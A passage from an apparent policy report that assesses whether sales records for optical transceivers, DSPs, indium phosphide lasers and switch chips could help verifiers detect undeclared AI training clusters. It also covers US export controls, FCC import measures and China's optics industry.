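金融界's *高盛全线上调光模块出货预测 2028年市场规模看至1480亿美元* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs also raised its own 2026 forecast for all modules of 800G or faster that month by 31 percent, or about 18 million modules. The increase came with less than four months of the year left and would supply the switches for more than 70 clusters of 100,000 accelerators. Optics companies that Goldman Sachs visited in China gave estimates of future world demand ranging from 130 to 200 million modules, according to 卜's *高盛大幅上修27/28年光模块需求，称供应链紧张将是明年最大出货瓶颈*.

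A verifier might instead subtract the modules needed by known accelerators from world shipments and see what is left. Goldman Sachs expects NVIDIA-based systems to fill 50,000 racks in 2026, which is 3.6 million GPUs at 72 per rack. At six modules per GPU, a high estimate, they would need about 22 million modules. TrendForce expects Google to need just over 6 million for nearly 4 million TPUs. Subtracting this total of about 28 million from the 78 million modules leaves 50 million, or 200 times as many as the hidden cluster would use.

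Most of the remainder surely has an innocent explanation, because the calculation leaves out eight-GPU servers, Amazon's and Huawei's chips, front-end networks, and spare parts. A verifier with full declarations could account for much more, but would have to explain 99.7 percent of world shipments before a gap of 250,000 modules would be noticeable. Design changes that alter the number of modules per chip would make this harder still. Goldman Sachs expects each chip in Google's ninth TPU generation to need twelve 1.6T modules from the second half of 2027, whereas TrendForce's figures for 2026 work out to about 1.5 fast modules per TPU.

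A million-accelerator cluster is the only one in the table that might visibly affect the world total. Its GPUs alone would need about 1.4 gigawatts, at the power per GPU that Lambda's figures imply, so a verifier would have a much better chance of noticing its power supply than its effect on that total.

### The view from one seller

The same order is much more noticeable to the company that receives it. At an assumed price of $500 each, 250,000 modules would cost $125 million, about 11 percent of Applied Optoelectronics' expected 2026 revenue. The company's ten largest customers accounted for 99 percent of its revenue in the second quarter. Its managers could not overlook a new customer of this size, and they would probably want to know who was paying.

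A builder could split its order among several sellers, but a verifier could not treat that as suspicious in itself, because honest buyers now do the same. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* reports LightCounting's finding that shortages have led cloud builders to move from two or three suppliers to between five and seven.

The shortages also make it harder for new buyers to get equipment. Applied Optoelectronics said that demand exceeded what it could supply by 20 to 40 percent and that it had sold its output through the second quarter of 2027. A builder who was not already a customer might have to pay in advance, wait several months, or buy through a company with an existing contract. Each option would involve more people in the purchase, which helps the verifier, but only while the shortage lasts.

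### What one order does to the odds

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a verifier's estimate. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | hidden cluster) / P(evidence | innocent buyer)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the evidence appears when the order is for a hidden cluster with how often it appears when the buyer is innocent.

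Suppose that buyers place 300 orders of 250,000 modules in a year, and that one is for a hidden cluster. Together, these orders roughly match world output in 2026, but the other numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Before an analyst looks at any details, the odds that a given order is for the hidden cluster are 1 to 299.

The verifier first checks whether the order looks like one for an AI back-end network, with short-reach modules, full bandwidth at every layer and a matching number of network cards. If 90 percent of orders for hidden clusters fit this description, and 60 percent of innocent orders also fit it because most large buyers are building declared AI clusters, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. A match on every point then raises the odds that the order is for a hidden cluster only to about 1 to 199, a probability of half a percent.

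The verifier next asks whether the order matches a declared site. Assume that 80 percent of orders for hidden clusters match no declared site and come with no explanation the verifier can check, and that the same is true of only 2 percent of innocent orders. The likelihood ratio for such an order is 40, which raises the odds that it is for a hidden cluster to about 1 to 5.

| | Hidden cluster | Innocent buyers |
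|---|---|---|
| All large orders | 1 | 299 |
| Orders that look like an AI back-end network | 0.9 | 179 |
| Those that also match no declared site | 0.72 | 3.6 |

An order that passes both tests has a 17 percent chance of belonging to the hidden cluster. That is too low for an accusation, but it justifies an inspection because the verifier would have only four or five such orders to investigate each year. The tests would also have a 28 percent chance of missing the hidden cluster's order.

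The result depends mostly on how many innocent orders remain unexplained:

- If the share is 10 percent instead of 2, the probability falls from 17 percent to 4.
- If it is 0.5 percent, the probability rises to 44 percent.

Better declarations would therefore help the verifier more than better analysis of the equipment. Sellers' records would also help, because they name buyers that public announcements may leave out. IEEE ComSoc's *AOI's Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* reports that an unnamed customer has committed to buying about $1.5 billion of 800G modules from Applied Optoelectronics in 2027. At $500 each, that would be 3 million modules, enough for the switches of a dozen large clusters. A verifier relying on public announcements would have to count this purchase as unexplained.

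The example also assumes that a hidden cluster exists. If the verifier thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of one, the probability that an unexplained order is the hidden one falls to about 2 percent. The probability also falls if the builder disguises the order, for example by buying the network cards elsewhere. If only 30 percent of hidden orders looked like AI networks, an order that passed both tests would have a 6 percent chance of being the hidden one, and the verifier would miss about three in four hidden orders.

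Splitting the order into ten parts of 25,000 modules would help the builder only if sellers and officials asked fewer questions about small orders, which they probably would. World output is enough for about 3,000 orders of that size, so the ten would make up the same share of orders as one undivided order among 300, and the verifier would have ten chances to find one of them.

### When optics add to a count of chips

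A cluster's share of the world's fast optics is close to its share of the world's accelerators, because accelerators create most of the demand for those optics. The NVIDIA racks and Google TPUs alone come to about 7.6 million chips in 2026, so 100,000 accelerators would be at most 1.3 percent of the year's supply. A three-layer cluster of that size would use 350,000 modules, including those at the network cards, or about 0.4 to 0.7 percent of the year's output. Counting other accelerators would lower the 1.3 percent figure and bring the two shares closer together.

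A verifier who could already count the chips reliably would therefore learn little from the total number of transceivers. Network orders are more useful where chip records have gaps. For example, an owner who had stored chips before an agreement took effect might still have to order the network later, when sellers and customs officers were paying attention. The verifier would not see such an order in world totals, but might find it by its buyer or destination.

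Network evidence is also valuable when the verifier already suspects someone. Suppose the verifier, after a smuggling investigation, puts the odds that a company is building a hidden cluster at 1 to 10. If the company then places a large order that matches no declared site, the likelihood ratio of 40 from the example would raise the odds to 4 to 1. This calculation is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. NVIDIA sells accelerators, switches and transceivers, so a single sale might produce both the smuggling evidence and the network order, in which case the order would add almost nothing.

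If an agreement stopped most new AI construction and demand for fast modules fell by 90 percent, there would be about 30 large orders a year instead of 300. With the same error rates, an unexplained order that looked like one for an AI network would have a two-in-three chance of belonging to the hidden cluster. But the halt would also leave millions of unused modules in warehouses and closed data centers, and a builder who obtained them would not need to order from a manufacturer.

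## Chips, lasers and the few firms that make them

Transceiver makers have to buy chips and lasers for their modules, and fewer firms make those parts than sell finished modules. The module market is itself fairly concentrated. Cignal AI (2026) estimates that the Chinese manufacturer Innolight took 34 percent of data center optics revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Eoptolink, also Chinese, took about 14 percent. Many smaller companies share most of the rest, but just two American companies design most of the digital signal processor (DSP) chips.

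People often call such parts chokepoints. Here the word means an input that meets four conditions:

1. **Necessary.** Nobody can build the kind of cluster an agreement restricts without it.
2. **Few makers.** A handful of companies supply nearly all of it, so their records would cover nearly every sale.
3. **Hard to replace.** A builder who wants to avoid those companies cannot find another maker or another design within a year or two.
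4. **Visible.** A maker or official who wants to know where the input went can find out.

Scarcity is not one of the conditions, because a shortage ends when factories catch up with demand. A government trying to withhold an input would care most about whether builders could replace it. A verifier would care at least as much about whether sales can be traced to buyers, because a sale is not useful evidence otherwise.

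### Parts per module

A transceiver divides its traffic among several lanes, each with its own stream of light. 李 reports that 1.6T modules commonly have eight lanes of 200 gigabits per second, and 800G modules usually have eight lanes of 100. Some modules use a separate electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) for each lane, with the laser and modulator combined on one chip. Others use continuous-wave lasers, which shine steadily while a separate silicon chip modulates the light. One continuous-wave laser can supply several lanes.

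The table gives typical numbers for one module and for the earlier example, a three-layer network connecting 100,000 accelerators at 800 gigabits per second each. The assumptions are two to four lanes per continuous-wave laser and one 128-port chip per switch.

| Part | One 800G module | One 1.6T module | Network for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSPs | 1 | 1 | 350,000 |
| EMLs, if the module uses them | 8 | 8 | 2.4 million |
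| Continuous-wave lasers, if it uses those | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0.6 to 1.2 million |
| Switch chips | 0 | 0 | 3,900 |

(The network's card-side modules have four 200-gigabit lanes instead of eight slower ones, to match the switches.)

These numbers will change. *Broadcom’s DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell* (Burke, 2026) describes a DSP for 1.6T modules with lanes of 400 gigabits per second. A module built around it could have four lanes and therefore half as many EMLs. DSP counts are easier to convert into module counts, because each module that uses a DSP has only one.

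### Switches and switch chips

InfiniBand still accounts for about a third of spending on AI back-end switches, and most of that money goes to NVIDIA. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Nvidia's Optical Ascent*, wrote that NVIDIA was using its control over the allocation of scarce GPUs to sell more network equipment, including more than $1 billion of its own transceivers. A customer who accepts such a bundle orders accelerators, switches and optics from one company. The quantities of the three should be consistent with one another, which would help a verifier check a declared site.

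NVIDIA's bundle of GPUs and InfiniBand switches is less useful for finding a hidden site, because a builder who bought GPUs from NVIDIA would already appear in its records. A builder with smuggled GPUs could buy Ethernet switches from Arista, Cisco or another company. Few companies make InfiniBand switches, but a builder doesn't need them and can easily use Ethernet switches instead. Ethernet switches are closer to being necessary, but too many companies sell them.

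Fewer companies make the chips inside the switches. Broadcom and Marvell sell switch chips to equipment makers, while NVIDIA and Cisco design chips for their own switches. Patel and Nishball described NVIDIA and Broadcom as the main rivals for this business. Almost every cluster needs switch chips; the exceptions rely on optical circuit switches or on racks with no back-end network.

A builder does not need the newest chips, however. Since the late 2010s, Broadcom has sold chips with a capacity of 12.8 terabits per second, an eighth of the capacity of the 128-port chips in the table. Each of these older chips can serve 128 ports at 100 gigabits per second, so 3,900 such chips could connect the same 100,000 accelerators. Training would be somewhat slower, as in the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example with 100-gigabit ports, but a state might accept that because the switches would look like ordinary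 cloud equipment.

### DSPs

Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) describes Broadcom and Marvell as a duopoly in fast DSPs and reports that Innolight and Eoptolink buy from both. *The Quiet Architect*, from the investment newsletter bepresearch, puts Marvell's share at roughly 70 percent but gives no basis for the figure. MaxLinear, a smaller American company, is trying to enter the 1.6T market, though Cignal AI notes that MaxLinear has delayed production.

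Marvell's position may weaken, since SemiAnalysis lists Broadcom, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta among the companies trying to remove its parts from their network designs. Even if they succeed, a few large American companies would probably still design most of the world's fast DSPs.

Digital signal processors (DSPs) fail a different condition, because a builder can do without them. Linear-drive modules and some copper cables have no DSPs. Linear-drive modules limit the choice of switches and network cards but require no new technology.

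It is also hard to tell from a DSP what it will be used for. According to Marvell's *PAM Optical DSPs*, the company's chips serve both front-end and back-end networks, and some work with either Ethernet or InfiniBand.

### Lasers and indium phosphide

Lasers come closest to being a chokepoint. EMLs and continuous-wave lasers for transceivers are made mainly of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that, unlike silicon, emits light efficiently. Lumentum is the leading maker of EMLs, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026). Coherent, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric also make fast lasers.

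TechInsights reports that demand for Lumentum's lasers exceeded its capacity by about 30 percent in 2025, so the company rationed them among its most important customers. Lumentum said in an earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, that long-term agreements had committed all its EML capacity through the end of 2027. It expected modules with continuous-wave lasers to lead the 1.6T market, though EML shipments would keep growing.

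NVIDIA has secured much of the supply. It invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, which together hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. LEDinside's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* dates the investments to March 2026 and reports that they came with long-term supply agreements. TrendForce found, in I-Connect007's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain*, that NVIDIA's purchases have pushed EML delivery times beyond 2027 and sent other buyers looking for new suppliers and designs. The shortage has concentrated supply for now, but it gives other companies a reason to enter the market.

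Cignal AI considers module assembly and testing a tighter constraint than lasers. But it was assessing how quickly other manufacturers could replace the Chinese module makers, not whether the world has enough lasers, so lasers and assembly and testing capacity could both be in short supply.

A builder could avoid indium phosphide lasers on short links by using short-reach (SR) modules, which contain another kind of laser, the VCSEL. SR modules can cover many links within a hall, but a cluster that fills several buildings would still need other modules.

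Lasers are also still needed as optics move closer to the switch chip, as Lumentum's *The Backbone of AI Infrastructure* says of the company's own products. With NVIDIA's co-packaged switches, the network in the table would need about 900,000 lasers, including those in the modules at the network cards, but it would no longer need most of its DSPs.

Indium phosphide wafers are even scarcer than the lasers made from them. Borecraft's *China’s InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact* (2026), a blog post, reports that China refines about 70 percent of the world's indium and has required export licenses for the wafers since February 2025. China cleared about 8,000 wafers for export in August 2025 and about 4,000 in May 2026. The price of a six-inch wafer rose from roughly $1,400 to about $5,000.

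Wafer sales are too far up the supply chain to help find a cluster, because even a large cluster would add too few for any seller to notice. If each EML takes up 0.2 square millimeters and half the lasers on a wafer work, a six-inch wafer would yield about 44,000. At that rate, 55 wafers would supply all 2.4 million EMLs for 100,000 accelerators.

| Input | Necessary | Few makers | Hard to replace | Visible to its maker |
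|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand switches | No | Yes | No | Often as far as the buyer |
| Ethernet switches | Almost always | No | No | Often as far as the buyer |
| Switch chips | Almost always | Yes, for the newest | Only the newest | As far as the switch maker |
| DSPs | No | Yes | Partly | As far as the module maker |
| Indium phosphide lasers | For longer optical links | Yes, for the fast types | Yes, at present | As far as the module maker |

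### Monitoring parts instead of modules

None of these inputs meets all four conditions, but their makers' records could still be useful, mainly because they may be easier to obtain than the optics companies' own. Chinese companies earn roughly 60 percent of data center optics revenue, by Cignal AI's estimate, and might refuse to share their records with a foreign verifier. But they buy most of their fast DSPs and high-end lasers from American and Japanese companies, whose governments could require reports. This advantage would shrink as Chinese substitutes improve.

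Broadcom and NVIDIA could each report on several components. Broadcom sells switch chips, DSPs and lasers. NVIDIA sells accelerators, switches and transceivers, and has supply agreements with the leading laser makers. A verifier with access to both companies' records could compare several parts of the same supply chain, but would depend heavily on their cooperation.

Moving up the supply chain from modules to their components does not make a hidden cluster's share of the market look any larger. Each module has one DSP, so the cluster takes the same small share of the world's DSPs as of the world's modules, and its share of the lasers would be about as small.

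The most promising use of these records is to check what module makers report. TrendForce expected shipments of nearly 63 million modules of 800G or faster in 2026, and Innolight would make about 21 million of them if its share of shipments matched its share of revenue. A verifier could compare the number of modules Innolight reported with the number of DSPs it had bought. If Innolight left the example's 350,000 modules out of its reports, the gap would be 1.6 percent. But some modules fail testing, and a growing company keeps spare chips in stock. Unless the verifier knew the amount of waste and stock to within about 1 percent, these could account for the gap.

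The main disadvantage is that Broadcom and Marvell don't normally know who will use the finished module. Innolight may sell it directly to a cloud company or to an equipment maker such as Cisco, which can sell it under its own label. Innolight also sells outside China under another brand, TeraHop. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that NVIDIA relies on heavily, could use a single shipment of chips in products for several customers.

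### One DSP from the foundry to the cluster

If a builder buys modules containing Marvell's 1.6T DSP through a reseller, a different company at each step in the supply chain holds the record a verifier would need.

| Step | Who holds the record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry makes the chip | The foundry, probably TSMC | How many wafers Marvell ordered |
| Marvell sells the chip | Marvell | Which module maker bought it |
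| The module maker assembles and tests the module | The module maker | Which module contains the chip, if the maker kept track |
| The module maker sells the module | The module maker | The reseller's name |
| The reseller sells it to the builder | The reseller | The buyer and perhaps a delivery address |
| The builder plugs it into a switch | The site's owner | The module's serial number and location |

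Chips are easiest to lose track of during assembly, when thousands of identical ones are built into modules with new serial numbers. A module maker that tracks its parts to handle defects could match chips to modules. Without such records, the verifier would know only that Marvell sold chips to the module maker and that the module maker sold modules to the reseller.

Even if records matched 90 percent of the parts at each of the last three links (chip to module, module to reseller, reseller to site), only 73 percent could be traced from chip to site. If a reseller refused to cooperate, none of the parts it sold could be traced to its customers' sites.

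The most important record is therefore the one that names the final buyer. Foundry and DSP records can show that the module maker or reseller has left something out, but they cannot substitute for that record.

The trail is more useful when followed backwards, from an installed module to its buyer. A switch can read its modules' serial numbers electronically, so an inspector inside an undeclared site could quickly collect thousands of them. The module maker could then look up who bought them, and the verifier could ask what else that buyer had ordered. This would help find a second site once the first was known.

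### What US export controls cover

The United States restricts exports of some network equipment, but its rules are poorly suited to finding clusters. The August 2026 version of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* has two main entries for such equipment.

Entry 4A003.g covers equipment designed to combine the performance of computers over external links faster than 2 gigabytes (16 gigabits) per second in one direction. A 400G link is 25 times as fast as that. The entry excludes passive equipment, connections inside a machine, and "network access controllers" (roughly, network cards). Its national-security control requires licenses for destinations including China, though an exception covers many friendlier countries. Stricter AI controls apply only if the equipment also meets the performance thresholds for AI chips.

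Entry 5A991 covers ordinary telecommunications equipment, including packet switches and optical transmission equipment. Its threshold for digital transmission equipment is 45 megabits per second, and an 800G transceiver is almost 18,000 times faster. The entry has only an anti-terrorism control, so exporters need a license for just a few countries, such as North Korea. Separate rules restrict sales to blacklisted companies, including Huawei.

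Equipment for local networks has to meet the telecommunications standards, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, so Ethernet switches seem to belong under 5A991. InfiniBand switches partly fit both descriptions, so their treatment depends on how the maker and the Commerce Department classify them. Entry 5A991 also covers parts specially designed for transmission equipment, which could include a transceiver's DSP, although chips have their own category in the list.

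The classification matters to a verifier because an exporter who applies for a license has to tell the government about the buyer. Most sales under 5A991 need no license, so they leave no such record. Under the same list, exporters of powerful computers to certain countries have to meet special reporting and record-keeping requirements for checks after delivery. A similar rule for large orders of switches or DSPs would give officials a list of buyers without requiring approval for each sale.

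Proposals for tighter export controls have concentrated on AI chips. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed selling China only chips slightly better than those it can make in quantity. Interconnect speed would be one of four measures used to set the limit. The limit would restrict how fast an exported chip could exchange data, but would not cover the switches and transceivers that connect it to other chips.

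The Federal Communications Commission has considered transceivers, but as an import issue. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) noted reports that the administration was drafting a ban on Chinese-made modules. In mid-September, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reported that the modules had avoided restrictions.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists general objections to wider export controls: smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies, alternative routes for the target country, and costs to American companies. All of these would apply to network equipment, and smuggling might be an even greater problem because transceivers are small and ordinary data centers buy the same models.

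Withholding DSPs from Innolight would harm American companies unusually directly. Cignal AI estimates that more than 60 percent of Innolight's business is with large American cloud companies, so a cutoff would delay data centers in the United States. China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths or the packaging and passive parts that go into optical modules. A reporting rule would avoid most of these problems, but it would cover only the sale to Innolight, so the verifier would still need Innolight's records to find the next buyer.

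## Chinese manufacturers and the monitoring of a Chinese program

Chinese companies make most of the world's optical transceivers, so a cluster builder in another country will often have to import them. The order then goes through customs with an invoice that names the buyer. A builder in China can buy the same modules domestically, without going through customs. A verifier outside China might therefore learn a lot from transceiver sales about clusters in other countries, but very little about clusters in China.

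Estimates of Chinese manufacturers' share of the optical transceiver market depend on what the researcher counts. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외* (iNews24, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research's 2025 figures of about two-thirds of shipments and 60 percent of revenue for data communication modules. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives 56 percent. *光模块、PCB接连被传限制，海外政策扰动被放大，多方解读来了* (财联社, 2026) puts the share at about 70 percent for 800G and 1.6T modules, the ones a verifier would most want to track.

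### The module makers

Zhongji Innolight, based in Shandong province, is the largest. Its revenue reached CNY 27.8 billion ($4.17 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 172 percent from a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026). If all of that revenue came from fast modules at Goldman Sachs's average price of about $580, the company sold about 7.2 million modules in three months. At that rate, it would sell the 350,000 modules in the earlier example of a 100,000-accelerator cluster in less than five days.

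Innolight's market share is highest in the newest products. In 2025 it had over 40 percent of the world market for 800G modules and an estimated 50 to 70 percent for 1.6T, according to *From optical modules to chips* (廖, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua. Eoptolink, in Chengdu, ranked second. Both sell to companies such as NVIDIA, Google and Amazon.

Innolight and Eoptolink earn most of their revenue abroad. The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026) reports that American customers provided 61.7 percent of Innolight's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly CNY 12 billion, and that Eoptolink earns 96 percent of its revenue abroad. Innolight has expanded plants in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024. By 2025 its plants outside China could meet American demand on their own, according to *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, an article in the semiconductor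 trade publication 半导体产业纵横.

This dependence on exports would make a large Chinese order stand out at Eoptolink. Cignal AI's market shares imply that Eoptolink's first-quarter revenue was about two-fifths of Innolight's, or CNY 8 billion. Apparently 4% of that, about $50 million, came from sales in China. At $500 each, the example's 350,000 modules would cost $175 million, more than three times as much. A state that wanted to hide such an order would do better to buy from a company with more sales in China.

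A Chinese program would have several domestic suppliers to choose from, since seven of the world's ten largest module makers are Chinese. Among the smaller suppliers, Dongshan Precision makes some of its own optical chips. Huagong Tech, in Wuhan, launched a 12.8-terabit module in March 2026 that has the capacity of eight 1.6T modules. An analyst who counted each of these as one 1.6T module would underestimate the network's capacity by a factor of eight.

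### A purchase that stays in China

A Chinese cloud company secretly building the 100,000-accelerator cluster could order switches from Huawei, H3C, ZTE or Ruijie, the best-known Chinese makers, and buy optical modules separately or in the same order.

| Step | Does it cross a border? | Who outside China might have a record |
|---|---|---|
| The module maker buys DSPs and lasers | Yes, if they are foreign | The parts maker and its government |
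| The module maker assembles and tests the modules | No | Nobody |
| The switch maker obtains switch chips | Yes, if they are foreign | The chipmaker and its government |
| The switch maker sells the switches to the cloud company | No | Nobody |
| The cloud company buys the modules | Only if a foreign plant made them | Customs and the plant in Thailand or Malaysia |
| The cloud company installs the network | No | Nobody |

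The steps that usually cross a border happen early, before anyone outside the cloud company needs to know about the cluster. The module maker may buy DSPs for general stock and decide months later which customer gets the finished modules.

Switch chips can be slightly easier to trace because some large Chinese cloud companies design their own switches and choose the chips. ByteDance's engineers wrote in 2024 that switches with Broadcom chips connected a training cluster of more than 12,000 GPUs. A chipmaker that helps a cloud company with such a design learns who the final user is, though not necessarily where the switches will go.

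Huawei is the hardest manufacturer to monitor. It designs accelerators, switch chips, switches and optical engines, and sells them together as a supernode, so several of the transactions in the table take place inside the company and need not generate invoices. US restrictions on sales to Huawei also give it a strong reason to avoid American parts. A cluster of CloudMatrix machines would need an exceptionally large number of transceivers, but a foreign verifier might see none of the orders.

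### Parts that China still imported in late 2026

Each imported part gives a foreign company a record of at least one sale, so a verifier can see less as Chinese parts replace imports. In late 2026, they had replaced some imports but not others.

Chinese module makers still bought most of their fast DSPs and high-end lasers abroad, and iNews24 reports that they remain far from self-sufficient in some advanced optical components. But 廖 writes that more than 90 percent of the supply chain in China's main optics regions is local. The accounts are compatible if that figure consists mostly of ceramic packages, precision structural parts and slower chips, because nearly all of a module's parts could come from Chinese companies while it still depended on an American DSP.

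DSPs appear to be the most dependable of the parts that Chinese companies still import for the fast modules they export. The builder of a hidden cluster could avoid imported DSPs by using linear-drive modules or accepting slower ones.

Lasers are further along. Yuanjie, a Chinese laser maker, was selling continuous-wave lasers for data center modules in volume by 2025, though the fastest EMLs remain harder to replace. According to Cailian Press (财联社), Dongshan said optical chips make up no more than 10 percent of the cost of a module's parts. A state could therefore pay far more than the market price for Chinese lasers without adding much to the cost of a cluster.

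A large training cluster does not need the newest switch chips, as the earlier example of Broadcom's 12.8-terabit chips showed. By 2024, Centec, a Chinese chip designer, had begun testing a 25.6-terabit chip with customers. In the same network, that chip would give each accelerator 200 gigabits per second instead of 100.

Module makers also depend on foreign test instruments. Overseas companies had about 84 percent of the Chinese market for optical communication testers, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Boom Sparks New Wave of Optical Communication Upgrades*. Sales of testers could help a verifier estimate how many modules a factory can make, but not where the modules go, because the factory uses the same testers for all its customers.

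A verifier could also use the DSP records to estimate how many modules stayed in China, by subtracting Chinese module exports from the number of DSPs that Chinese makers buy. At present, this estimate would be too rough to reveal one cluster. If Chinese companies make 70 percent of the 78 million fast modules that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2026, they need about 55 million DSPs. An error of 5 percent would be 2.7 million modules, enough for seven clusters of 100,000 accelerators.

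The method would work better if the plants in Thailand and Malaysia made all the modules for American customers. The DSPs for those modules would then never enter China, and most of the DSPs that did would be for Chinese networks. If those were enough for 10 million modules a year, the same 5 percent error would be 500,000 modules, enough for one cluster and part of another. The method would still be too coarse to detect one cluster reliably, but it would be a useful check on a total that China had declared.

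### The American plan to bar new Chinese modules

On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026) summarizes the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting American data centers. They hoped to publish the ban within the year, but the FCC could still change or shelve it.

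Nearly all electronics emit some radio waves, so new models need authorization from the FCC before anyone can sell them in the United States. Products on the FCC's "Covered List" of security risks cannot get authorization. The list began with particular companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 it has also included whole categories of foreign-made goods, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

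Such a category could cover Innolight's modules even if they came from Thailand. 观察者网's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, notes that such entries normally apply to anything made outside the United States unless the maker gets an exemption. But Reuters' sources expected exemptions for many non-Chinese suppliers, according to 观察者网's *美国被曝拟禁止进口中国新型号光模块* (2026).

Modules that already have authorization could still be sold. 康 and 周 (2026) write in *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？* that this would protect current 800G products, while 3.2T modules would clearly count as new. Some 1.6T models could count as either existing or new, depending on the FCC's definition.

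American technology companies opposed a broad ban. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, asked the FCC to focus on companies with clear links to foreign adversaries rather than list all foreign-made transceivers, according to 金融界's *FCC扰动再迎积极信号！光模块“一刀切”纳入限制清单概率进一步降低* (2026). Counterpoint's Neil Shah warned that Western makers could not replace the Chinese supply within a year or two. One industry source told 康 and 周 that the risk of leaks was almost nil because a transceiver only converts signals and has no function for storing or collecting data. This argument is weaker against the fear of disruption, since a faulty module can interrupt a link without reading any data.

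The reported ban is separate from *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), or FCC 26-50, which the FCC had adopted two weeks earlier. This rule covers "logic-bearing" components, meaning parts such as chips that process signals or data. The FCC now refuses to authorize a new device containing such a component from a company on the Covered List if it would have refused the device had that company made it. According to BTW Media, the rule can apply to optical transceivers.

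Innolight and Eoptolink are not on the Covered List, so the rule does not block their products. In October the FCC used the rule against two products with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Wiley's alert of October 27 gives the foreign-made categories on the list as drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots, so 半导体产业纵横 appears to be mistaken in writing that transceivers were added in July.

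| Measure | What it would restrict | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported import ban | New models of Chinese transceivers | No published rule |
| FCC 26-50 | New devices with certain parts from listed companies | In force since October 13 |
| Further FCC proposals | More components, with possible disclosure of parts lists | Under consideration |
| Senate bill S.5548 | Federal purchases of certain transceivers for critical systems | Introduced September 24, would apply five years after enactment |
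| Limits on Chinese test laboratories | Testing of equipment for the US market | FCC vote on October 29 |

In October, the FCC voted to block Chinese labs from testing U.S. equipment (Neenan, 2026). Of its actions that month, this was the most closely related to the transceiver trade. 财联社 had noted that the meeting's preliminary agenda contained no ban on Chinese modules, and the FCC announced none in November.

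In its Federal Register notice, the FCC asks whether manufacturers should have to disclose the hardware and software in their products. Such parts lists could help a verifier by showing which DSPs and lasers each module model uses, and so which foreign companies to ask how many they supplied. But the lists would cover only models for the American market, and a Chinese maker could use different parts in the modules it sells at home.

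### If the two supply chains separate

An import ban would not by itself stop Broadcom or Marvell from selling DSPs to Chinese module makers. Those makers would export fewer modules to the United States while still buying American chips, which would make it easier to estimate how many modules stayed in China. This benefit might last for some years, because the ban would not cover older models and 3.2T modules have not yet reached mass production.

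The longer-term effect on visibility would probably be negative. A company that earns most of its revenue from American customers has a reason to answer their questions about its suppliers and other sales. Without those customers, Innolight would have little to lose by refusing. It would also have unused factories and an incentive to sell cheaply at home, which would make modules easier for a hidden builder to get. Chinese makers that no longer had to satisfy American buyers could switch to Chinese DSPs sooner.

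Washington could speed this up by banning exports of DSPs as well. Such a ban might slow a Chinese program for a time, but it would remove the best foreign record of Chinese module production. A government would have to choose, for each type of part, between restricting its export and using it as evidence.

Outside China, separation would make monitoring easier for the United States. Han (2026) reports in *US curbs on Chinese optical modules cloud Taiwan suppliers* that industry sources expect Coherent and Lumentum to gain the most orders from a ban. Both are American companies, and the US government could require them to report their customers.

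### What Beijing could learn about American clusters

For now, Chinese suppliers know a great deal about the plans of American AI companies. 半导体产业纵横 reports that in April 2026 Google ordered 12 million near-packaged optical modules for three generations of TPU clusters, 60 percent from Innolight and 40 percent from Eoptolink. The number may be unreliable, because the publication was wrong about the Covered List. If it is roughly right, two Chinese companies can tell how large much of Google's construction program will be before Google builds it.

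An outsider could not easily estimate the number of accelerators from the order. It would be enough for 1 million TPUs at 12 modules each or 8 million at about 1.5 each, depending on which of the earlier ratios applies. The suppliers can estimate the number much more accurately, because they develop these products jointly with the cloud companies and would know how many modules each machine needs.

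The Chinese government could probably obtain this information. China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support intelligence work, and the authorities can also question a company's managers. In June the US Defense Department listed Innolight among companies it considers supporters of China's military. Innolight denies this, but Beijing has the legal power to demand the records either way.

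Beijing would learn from large orders when American companies expected to expand, how fast their networks would be and perhaps which accelerator they would use. It would learn less about location, since many modules go to switch and server manufacturers before they reach a data center. Beijing could also mistake stockpiled modules for new clusters. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, suggested that American buyers might stock up before a ban.

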